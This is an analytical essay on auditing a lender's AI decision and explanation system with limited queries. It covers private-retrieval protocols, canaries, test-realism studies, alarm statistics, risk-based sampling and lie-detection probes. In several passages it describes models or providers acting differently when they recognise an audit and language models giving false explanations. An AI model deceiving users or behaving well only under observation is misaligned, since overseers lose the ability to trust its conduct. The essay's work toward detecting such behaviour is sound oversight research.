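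Godinot and colleagues say that the auditor learns only the decisions in the sample, which would reassure a provider that wants to keep its model secret. That claim seems too strong. In the underlying scheme, each reply contains a whole encrypted column of the table, so the auditor could also decrypt decisions stored next to the chosen one.

### What the experiments found

To see how much the protocol helps, Godinot and colleagues trained models on three datasets covering credit card defaults, criminal defendants (the COMPAS records), and hate speech on Twitter (HateDay). They assumed that the provider wanted to hide half of the gap between two groups, and worked out how many answers it would alter in an ordinary audit and under R²esPIR. They then used the canary formula to calculate detection rates from those numbers, so the gaps come from real models but the detection rates do not come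 from actual audits. The table shows these rates for 50 canaries and *q* = 0.8.

| Records | Groups compared by | Smaller group's share | True gap (percentage points) | Ordinary audit | R²esPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Gender | 40% | 2.8 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit card | Education | 18% | 4.4 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit card | Marriage | 46% | 0.9 | 8% | 15% |
| Credit card | Age | 37% | 2.7 | 18% | 33% |
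| COMPAS | Gender | 19% | 14.8 | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS | Race | 34% | 16.4 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay | Language | 8% | 0.8 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection often roughly doubles, but it remains unlikely in most settings. The HateDay result is poor mainly because one group is so small, and a provider can change a small group's approval rate by altering very few answers. The gap between married and unmarried credit card customers is nearly the same as the HateDay gap, but the two groups are almost equal in size, and detection is more than five times as likely. With the HateDay figures, a 95% chance of detection would take about 5,250 canaries.

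Retrieval itself is fast. One retrieval took about 1 millisecond from a 128 KiB table, 117 milliseconds from 1 GiB and 3.6 seconds from 8 GiB. The smallest table holds about a million yes-or-no decisions, so retrieving a sample of 6,750 one at a time would take around seven seconds. These times exclude set-up, in which the provider has to label every candidate and prepare the commitment. The scheme also requires the auditor to store more than 1 GiB for an 8 GiB table, according to *Verifiable PIR with Small Client Storage* (Rathee, Lee and Popa, 2025). That paper's version needs 512 KiB, but the provider's server handles requests at about 40% of the speed.

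### Where the improvement comes from

A larger pool does not by itself make altered answers easier to find. In the credit card comparison by gender, a provider facing an ordinary audit alters 38 of 6,750 answers to close half of the gap. To do the same over a pool of 13,500, it would have to alter about 75, which is the same share, so a randomly drawn canary would be no more likely to hit an altered answer.

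The improvement comes from the luck of the draw. A provider that brings the gap in the pool down to exactly the permitted level will fail about half the time, because the auditor's random sample may show a larger gap than the pool. To pass reliably, it has to over-correct. According to the protocol's main theorem, it is enough for the provider to alter

(*d* − *ε* + √(2 ln(4/*δ*) / *n*_min)) × *N*_min

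answers, where *d* is the true gap in the pool, *ε* is the permitted gap, and *δ* is the risk of failure that the provider accepts. The smaller group has *n*_min members in the sample and *N*_min in the pool.

The square root is the safety margin. With *δ* at 20%, it is 4.7 percentage points in the gender comparison, where the whole gap is only 2.8. The margin exceeds the permitted gap in all seven settings. Because the provider can't reduce a gap below zero, Godinot and colleagues counted the changes that would remove it completely. The provider therefore removes the whole gap under R²esPIR but only half of it in the ordinary audit, which is why detection often doubles. A different permitted gap would have given a different ratio.

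The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough for the provider to pass, but fewer might also be enough, so the detection rates in the table are not guaranteed minimums. A standard normal approximation with the largest possible sampling error suggests that about 117 changes, rather than the 152 used for the published figures, would give the provider an 80% chance of passing in the gender comparison. The 50 canaries would then catch it about 29% of the time instead of 36%.

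A provider could stop at about 75 changes if it were willing to fail the fairness test in about half of all audits. The canaries would catch it only 20% of the time, as in the ordinary audit, but its total risk of exposure from both tests would be around 60%. The protocol therefore still helps when the provider makes fewer changes, though the canary figures alone don't show this.

### Committing explanations as well as decisions

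Godinot and colleagues designed R²esPIR for fairness audits of classifiers that answer yes or no. They extend their proof to another fairness measure and expect the proof to work for others, but they don't cover explanations. An auditor using the protocol on the lender's letters would have to add several things to it.

Each table entry would have to contain both the letter and the decision, so that the lender could not change one without the other. Four thousand letters of 2,000 characters each take up about 8 megabytes, so storage would not be a problem. A retrieval from a table 16 times that size took 28 milliseconds, so reading one letter would take less than three seconds even if it required a hundred retrievals.

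The edited applications would have to be in the candidate set from the start, because the auditor can't send new ones after reading the answers. Suppose the set contains 2,000 refused applications and a copy of each with a different postcode. The lender can see these pairs and will easily guess their purpose. Adding copies with other edits would make the purpose less obvious, but the lender would have to produce a decision and a letter for every copy.

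Suppose the lender states in every letter that the postcode played no part, although changing it would reverse 200 of the 2,000 refusals. If the auditor tolerates contradictions in 2% of the pairs, or 40, the lender has to get rid of 160 of the 200. It can do so by refusing 160 of the edited applications that it would normally approve, without rewriting any letters.

Canaries taken from real customers' letters would not reveal this, because the original applications would still get their usual answers. The auditor needs to use edited applications as canaries, and to send some through ordinary accounts before the audit to learn how the lender normally treats them. The lender alters 8% of the edited applications, so at a concealment rate of 0.8 the auditor needs 46 such canaries for a 95% chance of detection.

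If a language model writes the letters, the lender could generate several for each application and commit to the most convenient one. Because the model's output varies between runs, an honest letter will rarely match a customer's letter word for word, so the auditor would have to compare the reasons instead of the wording.

### What hiding the selection can't prevent

R²esPIR hides which answers the auditor reads, but not that an audit is taking place. The provider sees the whole candidate set and can prepare its answers to all of it. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge this limit and consider an alternative in which the provider runs its model on encrypted inputs, so there is no shared set to prepare for. This would be much slower and often require changing the model.

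A lender that falsely cites income to auditors and customers alike does not need to change its answers for an audit, so *m* and the chance of detection are both zero in the formula. Canaries that record the lender's usual answers can show that it treats the audit differently from ordinary business, but not that its usual explanations are false. To show that, the auditor still has to edit applications and compare the decisions with the letters.

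A language model might instead behave well on every candidate because the whole set looks like a test. Canaries can reveal this if their recorded answers are ones the model gave to real customers, because those include some of its usual deceptions and its honest answers in the audit will differ from them. If outsiders worked out what an honest system should say, the model's audit answers will match theirs and the canaries will reveal nothing. Suppose the model normally deceives in 10% of cases but never during the audit. Each canary from a real customer then has a 10% chance of revealing the change, so 29 of them give a 95% chance of detection. The model's ability to recognise canaries doesn't matter here, since it treats every candidate as a test.

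### Other ways to raise the concealment rate

An auditor who can't impose a protocol on the provider has to make the probes themselves less conspicuous.

| Method | Main cost | What it needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying the provider's real traffic | Privacy safeguards, and simulated tools for agents | Its private logs |
| Continuing public conversations | A second model to play the user, and suitable conversations | Ordinary access |
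| Spacing probes out | Weeks or months, during which the model may change | Nothing, though notice of updates helps |
| Ordinary users' accounts | Recruiting people, and legal risk | A public service that treats the auditor like anyone else |
| Canaries labelled by outsiders | Payment for each label, and honest disagreements | Nothing beyond ordinary access |

The best evidence for using real traffic comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past conversations with identifying details removed, kept everything up to one of the user's messages, and had a model write the next reply. They then asked GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was a test. It classified the replays as tests about as often as real traffic (5.12% and 5.38%), compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from each of the conventional tests.

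Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent's tool calls need responses. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools, and had a judge pick the real continuation from a pair. With a basic simulation, the judge picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses, and read-only network services.

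An outside auditor seldom has such logs, and a deceptive provider could choose which ones to hand over. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) instead replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. On average, the replays predicted how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in real use to within a factor of about three, but the errors were some 37 times larger for misbehaviour connected with agents' work. The study didn't test whether a model would notice that the conversations were old.

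An approach that takes less work is to continue a real conversation in a direction that tests the model. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut public coding sessions at a natural break and had another model play the user for up to three more exchanges. In one scenario, the agent's own password failed and a nearby file contained a colleague's. A judge compared each audit with genuine sessions and chose the audit as more realistic in 42% of pairs. The same comparison gave 43% for the original, entirely real sessions and 29% for scenarios invented from scratch.

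None of the 900 audits of the three models contained an outright statement by the model that it was being tested, and only five contained a suspicion. However, the realism comparison used only ten source sessions, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A related method, LURE, replays a real session and adds one request, which leaves less invented material that could reveal the test.

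Probes invented from scratch are harder to disguise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the model that writes the tests real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. The share of pairs in which a judge mistook the test for the real session rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. A realistic setting helps little, however, if the task itself looks like a test. When the scenario was an AI system about to be shut down, the share stayed near zero even with the real material. Rewriting the scenario raised the share to 15.0%, and adding the real material to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

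Using more computing power to write the tests also helps only partly. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the test-writing model drafted four versions of each message, revised them using criticism from a copy of the audited model, and sent the most convincing one. The share of tests judged more realistic than a genuine conversation rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The revised tests also tended to drift from what they were meant to examine.

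This method is a poor fit for an auditor with few queries. As described, preparing each message takes about 19 calls to the copy of the audited model, for criticism and comparisons. Those calls use up the budget if they count toward the auditor's query limit, and they could also reveal the audit if they go through the provider's own service.

For loan applications, the equivalent of a continued conversation is a real application with one detail changed. The auditor should not take the application from the lender's own files, because the lender could match the edited copy to the original. The auditor can instead use applications that people made to other lenders, if those people agree.

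Spacing probes out helps hide them only if their timing would otherwise give them away. It hides a pattern from people or software that read the logs, but makes no difference to a language model that starts every session afresh and isn't told the date. With spacing, the lender also has to answer early probes before seeing later ones, whereas in the model of Garcia Bourrée and colleagues the provider has the whole list before it answers. At one canary a day, 74 canaries take about two and a half months and 598 take about 20 months. During that time the lender may replace its model, and the auditor could mistake an innocent update for manipulation.

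Auditors can use ordinary accounts to avoid receiving a special service that a provider gives regulators. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, study a platform whose official interface for auditors runs a different model from the one its users get. They prove that an auditor who sees only the official interface can't detect this if the platform's answers there are fair. They propose comparing some of those answers with answers from the public interface.

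In a simulation of such a platform, a model predicted income from census data. The official interface recorded each person's gender, but the public one did not, so the auditor guessed it from first names and was right 94.2% of the time. When the auditor used 127 of 750 queries for comparisons, it caught the platform 70% of the time. Using about 340 caught the platform every time but left fewer queries for measuring the unfairness itself. The auditor also has to measure the accuracy of its guesses from independent data, because a platform that supplies this figure can overstate the error to make its manipulation look like wrong guesses.

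The comparison works only if the public interface also fails to recognise the auditor. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest changing network addresses and imitating normal users' behaviour. Loan applications also need real people, because an invented applicant could fail an identity check and might expose the auditor to a fraud charge. Each volunteer can make only a few applications before the repetition looks odd, so the auditor should save ordinary accounts for the canaries and the most revealing edits.

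Paying outsiders to label canaries is easier, but even an honest model will disagree with some of the labels, as it would with repayment records. Godinot and colleagues count a single altered canary as proof of manipulation, but their credit card models were right only about 82% of the time. An honest model with that accuracy would disagree with about nine of 50 correctly labelled canaries. Even the hate speech model, which was right 95% of the time, would disagree with at least one of 50 in more than nine audits out of ten. The auditor would have to allow for a normal number of disagreements, and would need more canaries to detect manipulation beyond that number.

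Outsiders' labels for explanations are more useful when the lender publishes its criteria. If an application meets every published criterion except the minimum income, a letter that blames anything else is either mistaken or deliberately false. An auditor can easily prepare many such cases, but the lender has the least reason to lie in them.

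## Dividing a query budget between coverage and certainty

The check used on the answers will sometimes flag an honest one, however well the auditor disguises the probes. The auditor can send more probes of the same kind to make the result more certain, or use those queries to test more of the lender's business, but a small budget rarely allows enough of both.

### Counting alarms

If a check has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance that it passes 50 honest answers in a row is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. An audit of 50 answers from an honest lender therefore raises at least one false alarm about 92% of the time, so the auditor has to count alarms instead of accusing the lender at the first one.

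In 50 probes, an honest lender causes two or three alarms on average and has a less than 4% chance of causing six or more. The auditor could decide in advance to accuse the lender only if there are at least six. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) controls false alarms for a whole audit in a similar way. It tests companies that resell access to language models and may secretly serve a cheaper one. The auditor asks five simple questions 50 times each and combines the results into a single test with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

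A threshold that protects an honest lender can also protect a dishonest one. Suppose the lender gives a false reason in 5% of refusals (*r*) and fails to recognise 80% of the probes (*q*), and the check catches 90% of the false reasons. Only 0.8 × 5%, or 4%, of the probes then get a false reason. The check flags 90% of those, along with 5% of the other 96%:

alarm rate = 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.036 + 0.048 = 8.4%.

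The lender's deception raises the alarm rate only from 5% to 8.4%, and more than half of the alarms are still false. With 50 probes and a threshold of six, the auditor would catch this lender about 24% of the time.

To find out how many probes would be enough, let *n* be their number and *p* the alarm rate. The number of alarms averages *np*, with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). An honest lender should exceed the threshold only 5% of the time, so the threshold has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above the honest average. The deceptive lender should fall below it only 5% of the time, so it also has to lie 1.645 standard deviations below the deceptive average:

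0.05*n* + 1.645√(0.05 × 0.95 × *n*) = 0.084*n* − 1.645√(0.084 × 0.916 × *n*).

Solving for √*n* gives

√*n* = 1.645 × (0.218 + 0.277) / (0.084 − 0.05) ≈ 24,

so the auditor needs about 570 probes. With that many, an honest lender causes about 29 alarms on average and the deceptive one about 48, and the threshold lies at about 37.

The answer changes quickly with the assumptions, because the formula squares the gap between the two alarm rates.

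| Change to the example | Probes needed |
|---|---|
| None | 570 |
| The lender recognises no probes | 390 |
| The lender recognises half of the probes | 1,350 |
| False reasons in 10% of refusals | 170 |
| False reasons in 1% of refusals | 12,000 |
| False-positive rate of 1% | 200 |
| False-positive rate of 1%, but the check catches only 60% of false reasons | 400 |

The last row suggests that an auditor who can adjust the check should usually make it stricter. A check that misses four false reasons in ten but rarely flags an honest lender needs fewer probes than the original check.

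### Knowing the check's own error rates

The 570 figure assumes that the auditor knows the false-positive rate exactly. If the rate were really 8.4%, an honest lender would trigger as many alarms as the deceptive one. An auditor who estimates the rate from answers known to be honest must also allow for error in that estimate. With equal numbers of probes and known honest answers, the auditor would need about 1,000 of each.

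Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, study this problem for language models that grade other models' answers. They use a correction dating from 1978, which for the lender's audit becomes

share of deceptive answers = (alarm rate − false-positive rate) / (share of deceptions caught − false-positive rate).

An alarm rate of 8.4% gives 0.034/0.85, or 4%, and dividing by the concealment rate of 0.8 gives the lender's true rate of 5%. Lee and colleagues also calculate a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about the check's accuracy. In one of their examples, the grader correctly marks 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Even with unlimited graded answers, narrowing the interval to less than ten percentage points takes about 200 human-labelled examples.

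Their variance formula also shows which examples to label. In the lender's case, about 17 of every 18 labeled examples should be honest answers, because the false-positive rate affects 96% of the probes and the detection rate only 4%.

A check that catches few deceptions can make a dishonest system look clean. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies language models that monitor transaction-handling agents, and puts one monitor's detection rate at roughly 20%. That monitor reported no defects in one set of conversations, which the paper treats as uninformative about the true rate. Similarly, if the auditor's check never flags honest letters but catches only a fifth of the false ones, 300 probes without an alarm rule out only deception rates above about 5%. With a perfect check, the same result would rule out rates above about 1%.

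### Deception that affects only one topic

Now suppose the check is perfect and the lender recognises no probes. If the lender gives false reasons in 5% of all refusals, 59 random probes give a 95% chance of at least one hit. But the lender might do this in only one topic out of twenty, such as loans for home repairs. If the topics are equally common, the chance that a random probe finds a false reason falls to 0.05/20, or 0.25%, and the auditor needs

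ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0025) ≈ 1,200 probes.

*Uncovering the Tells* (2026) derives the same kind of penalty for tests of whether a language model has trained on a particular text. If only a share *ρ* of the positions in the text carry signal, an auditor who samples positions uniformly needs about 1/*ρ* times as many as one who knows which positions carry it.

Sending 59 probes to each of the twenty topics takes 1,180 probes, almost as many as random sampling needs when the topics are equally common. The saving is much larger when the affected topic is rare. If repair loans account for only 1% of refusals, random sampling takes about 6,000 probes, while sending 59 per topic still takes 1,180.

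However, checking equal numbers from each group is a poor way to estimate the overall rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions by the model's stated confidence, then simulated estimating its overall accuracy from 200 checked answers. With equal numbers from each group, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points, because small groups took up too many of the checks. Dividing the checks in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.46 points. Neyman allocation, which also gives more checks to groups whose results vary more, reduced it only to 2.41 points and requires the auditor to know that variation in advance.

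Choi and colleagues also calculate what an auditor can conclude from checking answers that were not chosen at random. Suppose the lender has sent 8,000 refusal letters, and the auditor checks 200 and finds them all honest. Without random selection, the share of honest letters among all 8,000 could be anything from 2.5% to 100%.

Deception confined to a small share of topics is much harder to find with an imperfect check. With the check from the first example and a concealment rate of 0.8, false reasons in one topic out of twenty raise the overall alarm rate only from 5% to 5.17%. Detecting this takes about 180,000 probes. The auditor does much better by counting alarms separately for each topic, because the rate in the affected topic rises to 8.4%. However, an auditor who ran twenty separate tests, each with a 5% error rate, would wrongly accuse an honest lender 64% of the time, so each topic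 needs a higher threshold. With that higher threshold, the auditor needs about 990 probes per topic, or roughly 20,000 in total.

Spending more queries on each case can therefore make the overall conclusion less reliable. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026) found this in tests of models that write programs for computer-aided design. With a fixed budget, checking each program more thoroughly meant covering fewer tasks and fewer of each model's attempts, which sometimes made the results less reliable overall. No level of thoroughness was best in every case.

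### Sampling by risk

An auditor who suspects certain topics can probe those topics more heavily. Suppose the auditor puts 80% of the probes into four of the twenty topics and spreads the rest over the other sixteen. The table again assumes a perfect check and a lender that recognises no probes.

| Plan | Probes for a 95% chance of a hit | Chance of a hit with 300 probes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 1,200 | 53% |
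| By risk, and the deception is in one of the four topics | 300 | 95% |
| By risk, and the deception is elsewhere | 4,800 | 17% |

With 300 probes, sampling by risk beats uniform sampling on average only if there is at least a 46% chance that the four topics include the affected one. Four topics picked at random would include it 20% of the time, so the auditor needs fairly good grounds for suspecting the four it picks. The auditor must also keep those suspicions secret, since a lender that knows them can move its deception to other topics.

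Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, measured both outcomes in a related audit. A client pays a provider to fine-tune a language model, and the auditor repeats selected training steps to check whether the provider carried them out as agreed. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual the provider's records look, takes 80% of the sample from the top 15%, and draws the rest from all remaining steps.

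In a run of 100 steps, the researchers quadrupled the learning rate at five steps, two of which were in the high-risk group. Sampling by risk needed 12 steps for a 90% chance of selecting an altered one, compared with 37 for uniform sampling, and the audit took 49% less time. With ten altered steps, five of them in the high-risk group, sampling by risk needed 6 steps instead of 20, and the audit took 67% less time.

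When the researchers skipped five updates instead, none were in the high-risk group. Sampling by risk then needed 46 steps, compared with 37 for uniform sampling, and the audit took 38% longer. With that budget, the auditor checks all 15 high-risk steps without finding a skipped update, then draws 31 from the rest. The disadvantage is greater with a small budget. By Xia and colleagues' formula, ten checks chosen by risk would have an 11% chance of including a skipped update, compared with 42% for uniform sampling.

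They used their knowledge of which steps they had altered to set these budgets, but a real auditor would not know which steps were altered. The provider also supplies the records used for the ranking, so it can try to make the altered steps look ordinary.

### When the audited party reacts to the budget

If lenders know how many audits to expect, the size of the budget can affect how many of them lie. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) analyse a large group of people who each claim a payment and may lie to get a higher one. The auditor announces a policy, everyone works out whether lying pays, and the group settles on the outcome that is worst for the auditor. Auditing a liar always exposes the lie and brings a penalty.

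Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit with three levels, paying $100, $200 and $300, and the penalty for a false claim is $500. If everyone claims $300 and the auditor can check 200 people, each person faces a 20% chance of an audit and an expected penalty of $100. Someone entitled to $200 gains $100 by lying, so honesty is no better, and people entitled to $100 gain even more from lying. Everyone claiming the highest payment is therefore a stable outcome. In general, this happens whenever the number of audits is at most

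number of people × (highest payment − second-highest payment) / penalty for falsely claiming the highest.

Below this threshold, no way of dividing the audits can rule out the bad outcome. The auditor's best policy is to use them all on people who claim the highest payment, so as to at least collect penalties.

Above the threshold, the auditor can announce that if too many people claim the highest payment, all the audits will go to that group. If everyone lies, lying is then no longer profitable for everyone. Das and colleagues show that such threats can lead to a better outcome, although the best outcome possible within the budget may still include some lying.

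To make lying as unattractive as possible, the auditor should start with the claim that is most profitable to lie about and check a larger share of those claims until the next most profitable lie is equally tempting. The auditor should then check both kinds. In the example, the auditor checks 40% of the claims for $300 and 20% of the claims for $200, after which no lie pays more than $100. If everyone is honest, and 100 people claim $300 and 300 claim $200, this takes only 100 audits. The auditor still needs capacity for more than 200, because if everyone were lying, 100 audits would be too few to give anyone a reason to stop.

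For explanations, the closest match is a regulator that oversees many lenders. Suppose there are 200 lenders, each gains $1 million from false refusal letters, and the fine is $10 million. If every lender lies, the regulator needs more than 20 audits to make honesty the better choice. If an audit catches a lying lender only 70% of the time, the regulator needs at least 29. Raising the fine would reduce both numbers. This approach wouldn't deter a model that deceives on its own initiative, unless fines or audits somehow affect what it does.

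### Using a cheap check to select cases for a costly one

In staged testing, the auditor runs a check that needs few queries on every case, then runs one that needs more queries only on the cases the first check flags. If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, their false-positive rates multiply. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of language models that search for security flaws, gives an example in which 5% of cases are real flaws. The first check catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 30% of the other cases. The second catches 85% and wrongly flags 10%. The share of flagged cases that are real flaws rises from 14% after the first check to 57% after both, but together the checks catch only 76.5% of the flaws.

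Suppose the lender's auditor adds a second check that takes 12 queries per alarm, confirms 80% of the real deceptions that reach it, and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. The combined false-positive rate falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the share of deceptions caught falls from 90% to 72%. The auditor can then tell the two lenders apart with about 150 probes, using two confirmed alarms as the threshold. If the lender is deceptive, about 13 first alarms need the second check, so the audit takes around 300 queries instead of 570.

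This saving disappears if both checks fail on the same letters. *Agentic Security* warns that this tends to happen when both checks are prompts to models from the same family. A more basic problem is that a deception the first check misses never reaches the second. For example, the lender's false references to income would pass a first check on wording, so no later check could catch them. The multi-query check for tampered classifiers reduces this problem by examining the cases that passed, at the risk of more false alarms.

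In tests, staged judging has lowered costs but improved accuracy little. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a cheap model graded answers and passed some on to a language model. On most datasets, the combination matched the best language-model judge for less than half its cost, but it rarely beat the best single judge by more than two or three percentage points. The staged judges in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) met their accuracy guarantees while using the strongest model for fewer than 30% of cases.

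A cheap judge can also be too inaccurate to save anything. Choi and colleagues asked whether a language-model judge reduces the number of human labels needed to measure a model's accuracy, counting the labels needed to measure the judge's own errors. It did so for only 6 of 56 pairs of judge and model on text questions, and for none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken about four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly, because it accepted too many wrong answers. With the cost of running the judge included, the six pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55.

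*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a rule for an auditor who wants to estimate a rate and sends a random share of cases to the costly check. With yes-or-no results, the cheap check is worth using only if its error rate is below

variance of the costly results × price of the costly check / combined price of both.

If 5% of letters are deceptive and the two methods take 12 queries and one query, the limit on the check's error rate is 0.0475 × 12/13, or about 4.4%. A check that catches 90% of deceptive letters and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones is wrong 5.25% of the time, so it does not help. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of honest letters, it would be wrong 1.45% of the time and well worth using.

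### What access, data and compute buy

An auditor could also ask for a different kind of resource. Goyal and colleagues measured how far access to a model's internals, more data and larger detectors can replace one another. They trained neural networks on three audit tasks, varied these resources, and looked for combinations that worked equally well. The lowest level of access was the output alone. The next level added a raw score or word probabilities, and the highest added the hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output.

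The number of queries and the size of the detector mattered more than access for estimating the gap in a classifier's average predictions between two groups. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the detector was fairly large. A larger detector reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while giving the auditor more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, which the auditor already sees.

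For detecting substituted answers, the detector's level of access to the model mattered most. With predictions alone, detectors reached an AUROC of about 0.50, and more data or compute did not improve it. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer added 0.05. When detectors had access to more than predictions, more data helped up to about 100 inputs per model.

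This finding applies to a detector that receives one input and one reported answer at a time. Goyal and colleagues did not test audits that compare answers, such as paired applications and canaries.

For lies by language models, nearly all of the benefit of access to hidden layers came from the one closest to the output. It raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. A detector trained on 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layers reached 0.90, compared with 0.92 for one trained on 100 transcripts with a single hidden layer and 0.98 for one trained on 3,000 transcripts with a single layer. Making the detector 25 times larger raised the AUROC by at most 0.035. Mistral's model was an exception, because deeper layers kept helping and more data could make up for missing layers.

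The transcripts in these comparisons are training data for the detector, so "3,000 transcripts" does not mean 3,000 queries per audit. Once trained, the detector judges a lie from a single reply. The detector for substituted answers was also trained beforehand, on about 1,050 other classifiers. The fairness task is the only one where the query count, 4 to 100, applies to each new audit.

The training data may still be hard for an outsider to get. Goyal and colleagues used models whose instructions told them either to lie or to answer truthfully, and trained a separate detector for each model. The lender's auditor can't change the instructions of the lender's system. If the lender uses a model that anyone can run, the auditor could train a detector on a private copy, but the lender's own instructions or further training might make the detector less accurate.

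The drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds of lies is an average over several kinds, including denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions and choosing a different answer from the one the model gives under neutral conditions. The detectors for the Llama and Mistral models fell to about chance on the second kind. More training data usually made detectors with access to hidden layers slightly worse on new lies, probably because they learned details specific to the training lies.

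Providers can combine these tools more efficiently than an outsider can. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier work in which an activation classifier screened every conversation and a language model examined only the suspicious ones. The combination achieved most of the language model's performance while using little more compute than the classifier alone.

### A budget for the lender

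Suppose several brokers who can request provisional loan decisions for their clients agree to help the auditor. The lender uses a language model and charges brokers what the model's vendor charges. When Miao and colleagues checked vendors' prices on 18 September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol both cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text. A 1,500-token application and a 500-token letter would therefore cost $0.008 in total. The smaller GPT-6 Luna would cost about a twentieth of that.

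The remaining figures in this budget are invented. The auditor wants to detect false reasons in 10% of refusals and has measured a concealment rate of 78%. The first check takes two queries, one with the original application and one with only the postcode changed. It raises an alarm if the lender refuses the first and approves the second, but the refusal letter doesn't mention location. The check catches 90% of the false reasons and, because the model's decisions vary, has a false-positive rate of 5%.

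After an alarm, the auditor submits each version four more times and counts the case as confirmed only if the lender refuses all four originals and approves all four edited copies. If the postcode makes no difference, the chance of this is at most 1 in 256, whatever the applicant's chance of approval. The follow-up confirms 80% of real cases. Each refusal then has a 0.78 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 5.6%, chance of producing a confirmed case, so the auditor needs 52 refusals for a 95% chance of at least one.

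The lender works in ten regions of equal size, and the auditor compares a random sample of 52 refusals from the whole business with 52 from each region.

| | 52 refusals in total | 52 refusals per region |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries | 30 queries | 30 queries |
| First check | 104 queries | 1,040 queries |
| Follow-up of alarms | About 50 queries | About 240 queries |
| Test of whether the omission follows the lender's gain | 25 queries | 25 queries |
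| Total | About 210 queries | About 1,340 queries |
| Price of the queries | $1.70 | $11 |
| Chance of a confirmed case if all regions are affected | 95% | Almost 100% |
| Chance of a confirmed case if one region is affected | 25% | 95% |

An honest lender has at most a 1% chance of a wrongly confirmed case in the smaller audit, and up to about 10% in the larger one. Repeating the follow-up once for any confirmed case would reduce both figures to less than 0.1%.

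The price of the queries hardly matters, since the larger audit would cost only about $64 even if the model wrote 4,000 tokens of reasoning before each letter. Brokers' time matters more. At five minutes per application, the larger audit takes about 110 hours. If the auditor sends no more than 20 applications a day to avoid attention, it takes 67 working days, compared with 11 for the smaller one. The follow-ups are the most conspicuous part because each involves ten nearly identical applications. The auditor should therefore spread them over different brokers and leave them until last.

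The auditor can start with the smaller audit and decide later whether to expand it. Its 52 randomly chosen refusals include about five from each region, and these can count towards the larger audit. If the smaller audit confirms a case, the auditor can stop and report it. If it finds nothing, the auditor can continue region by region, as long as the lender has not noticed the audit.
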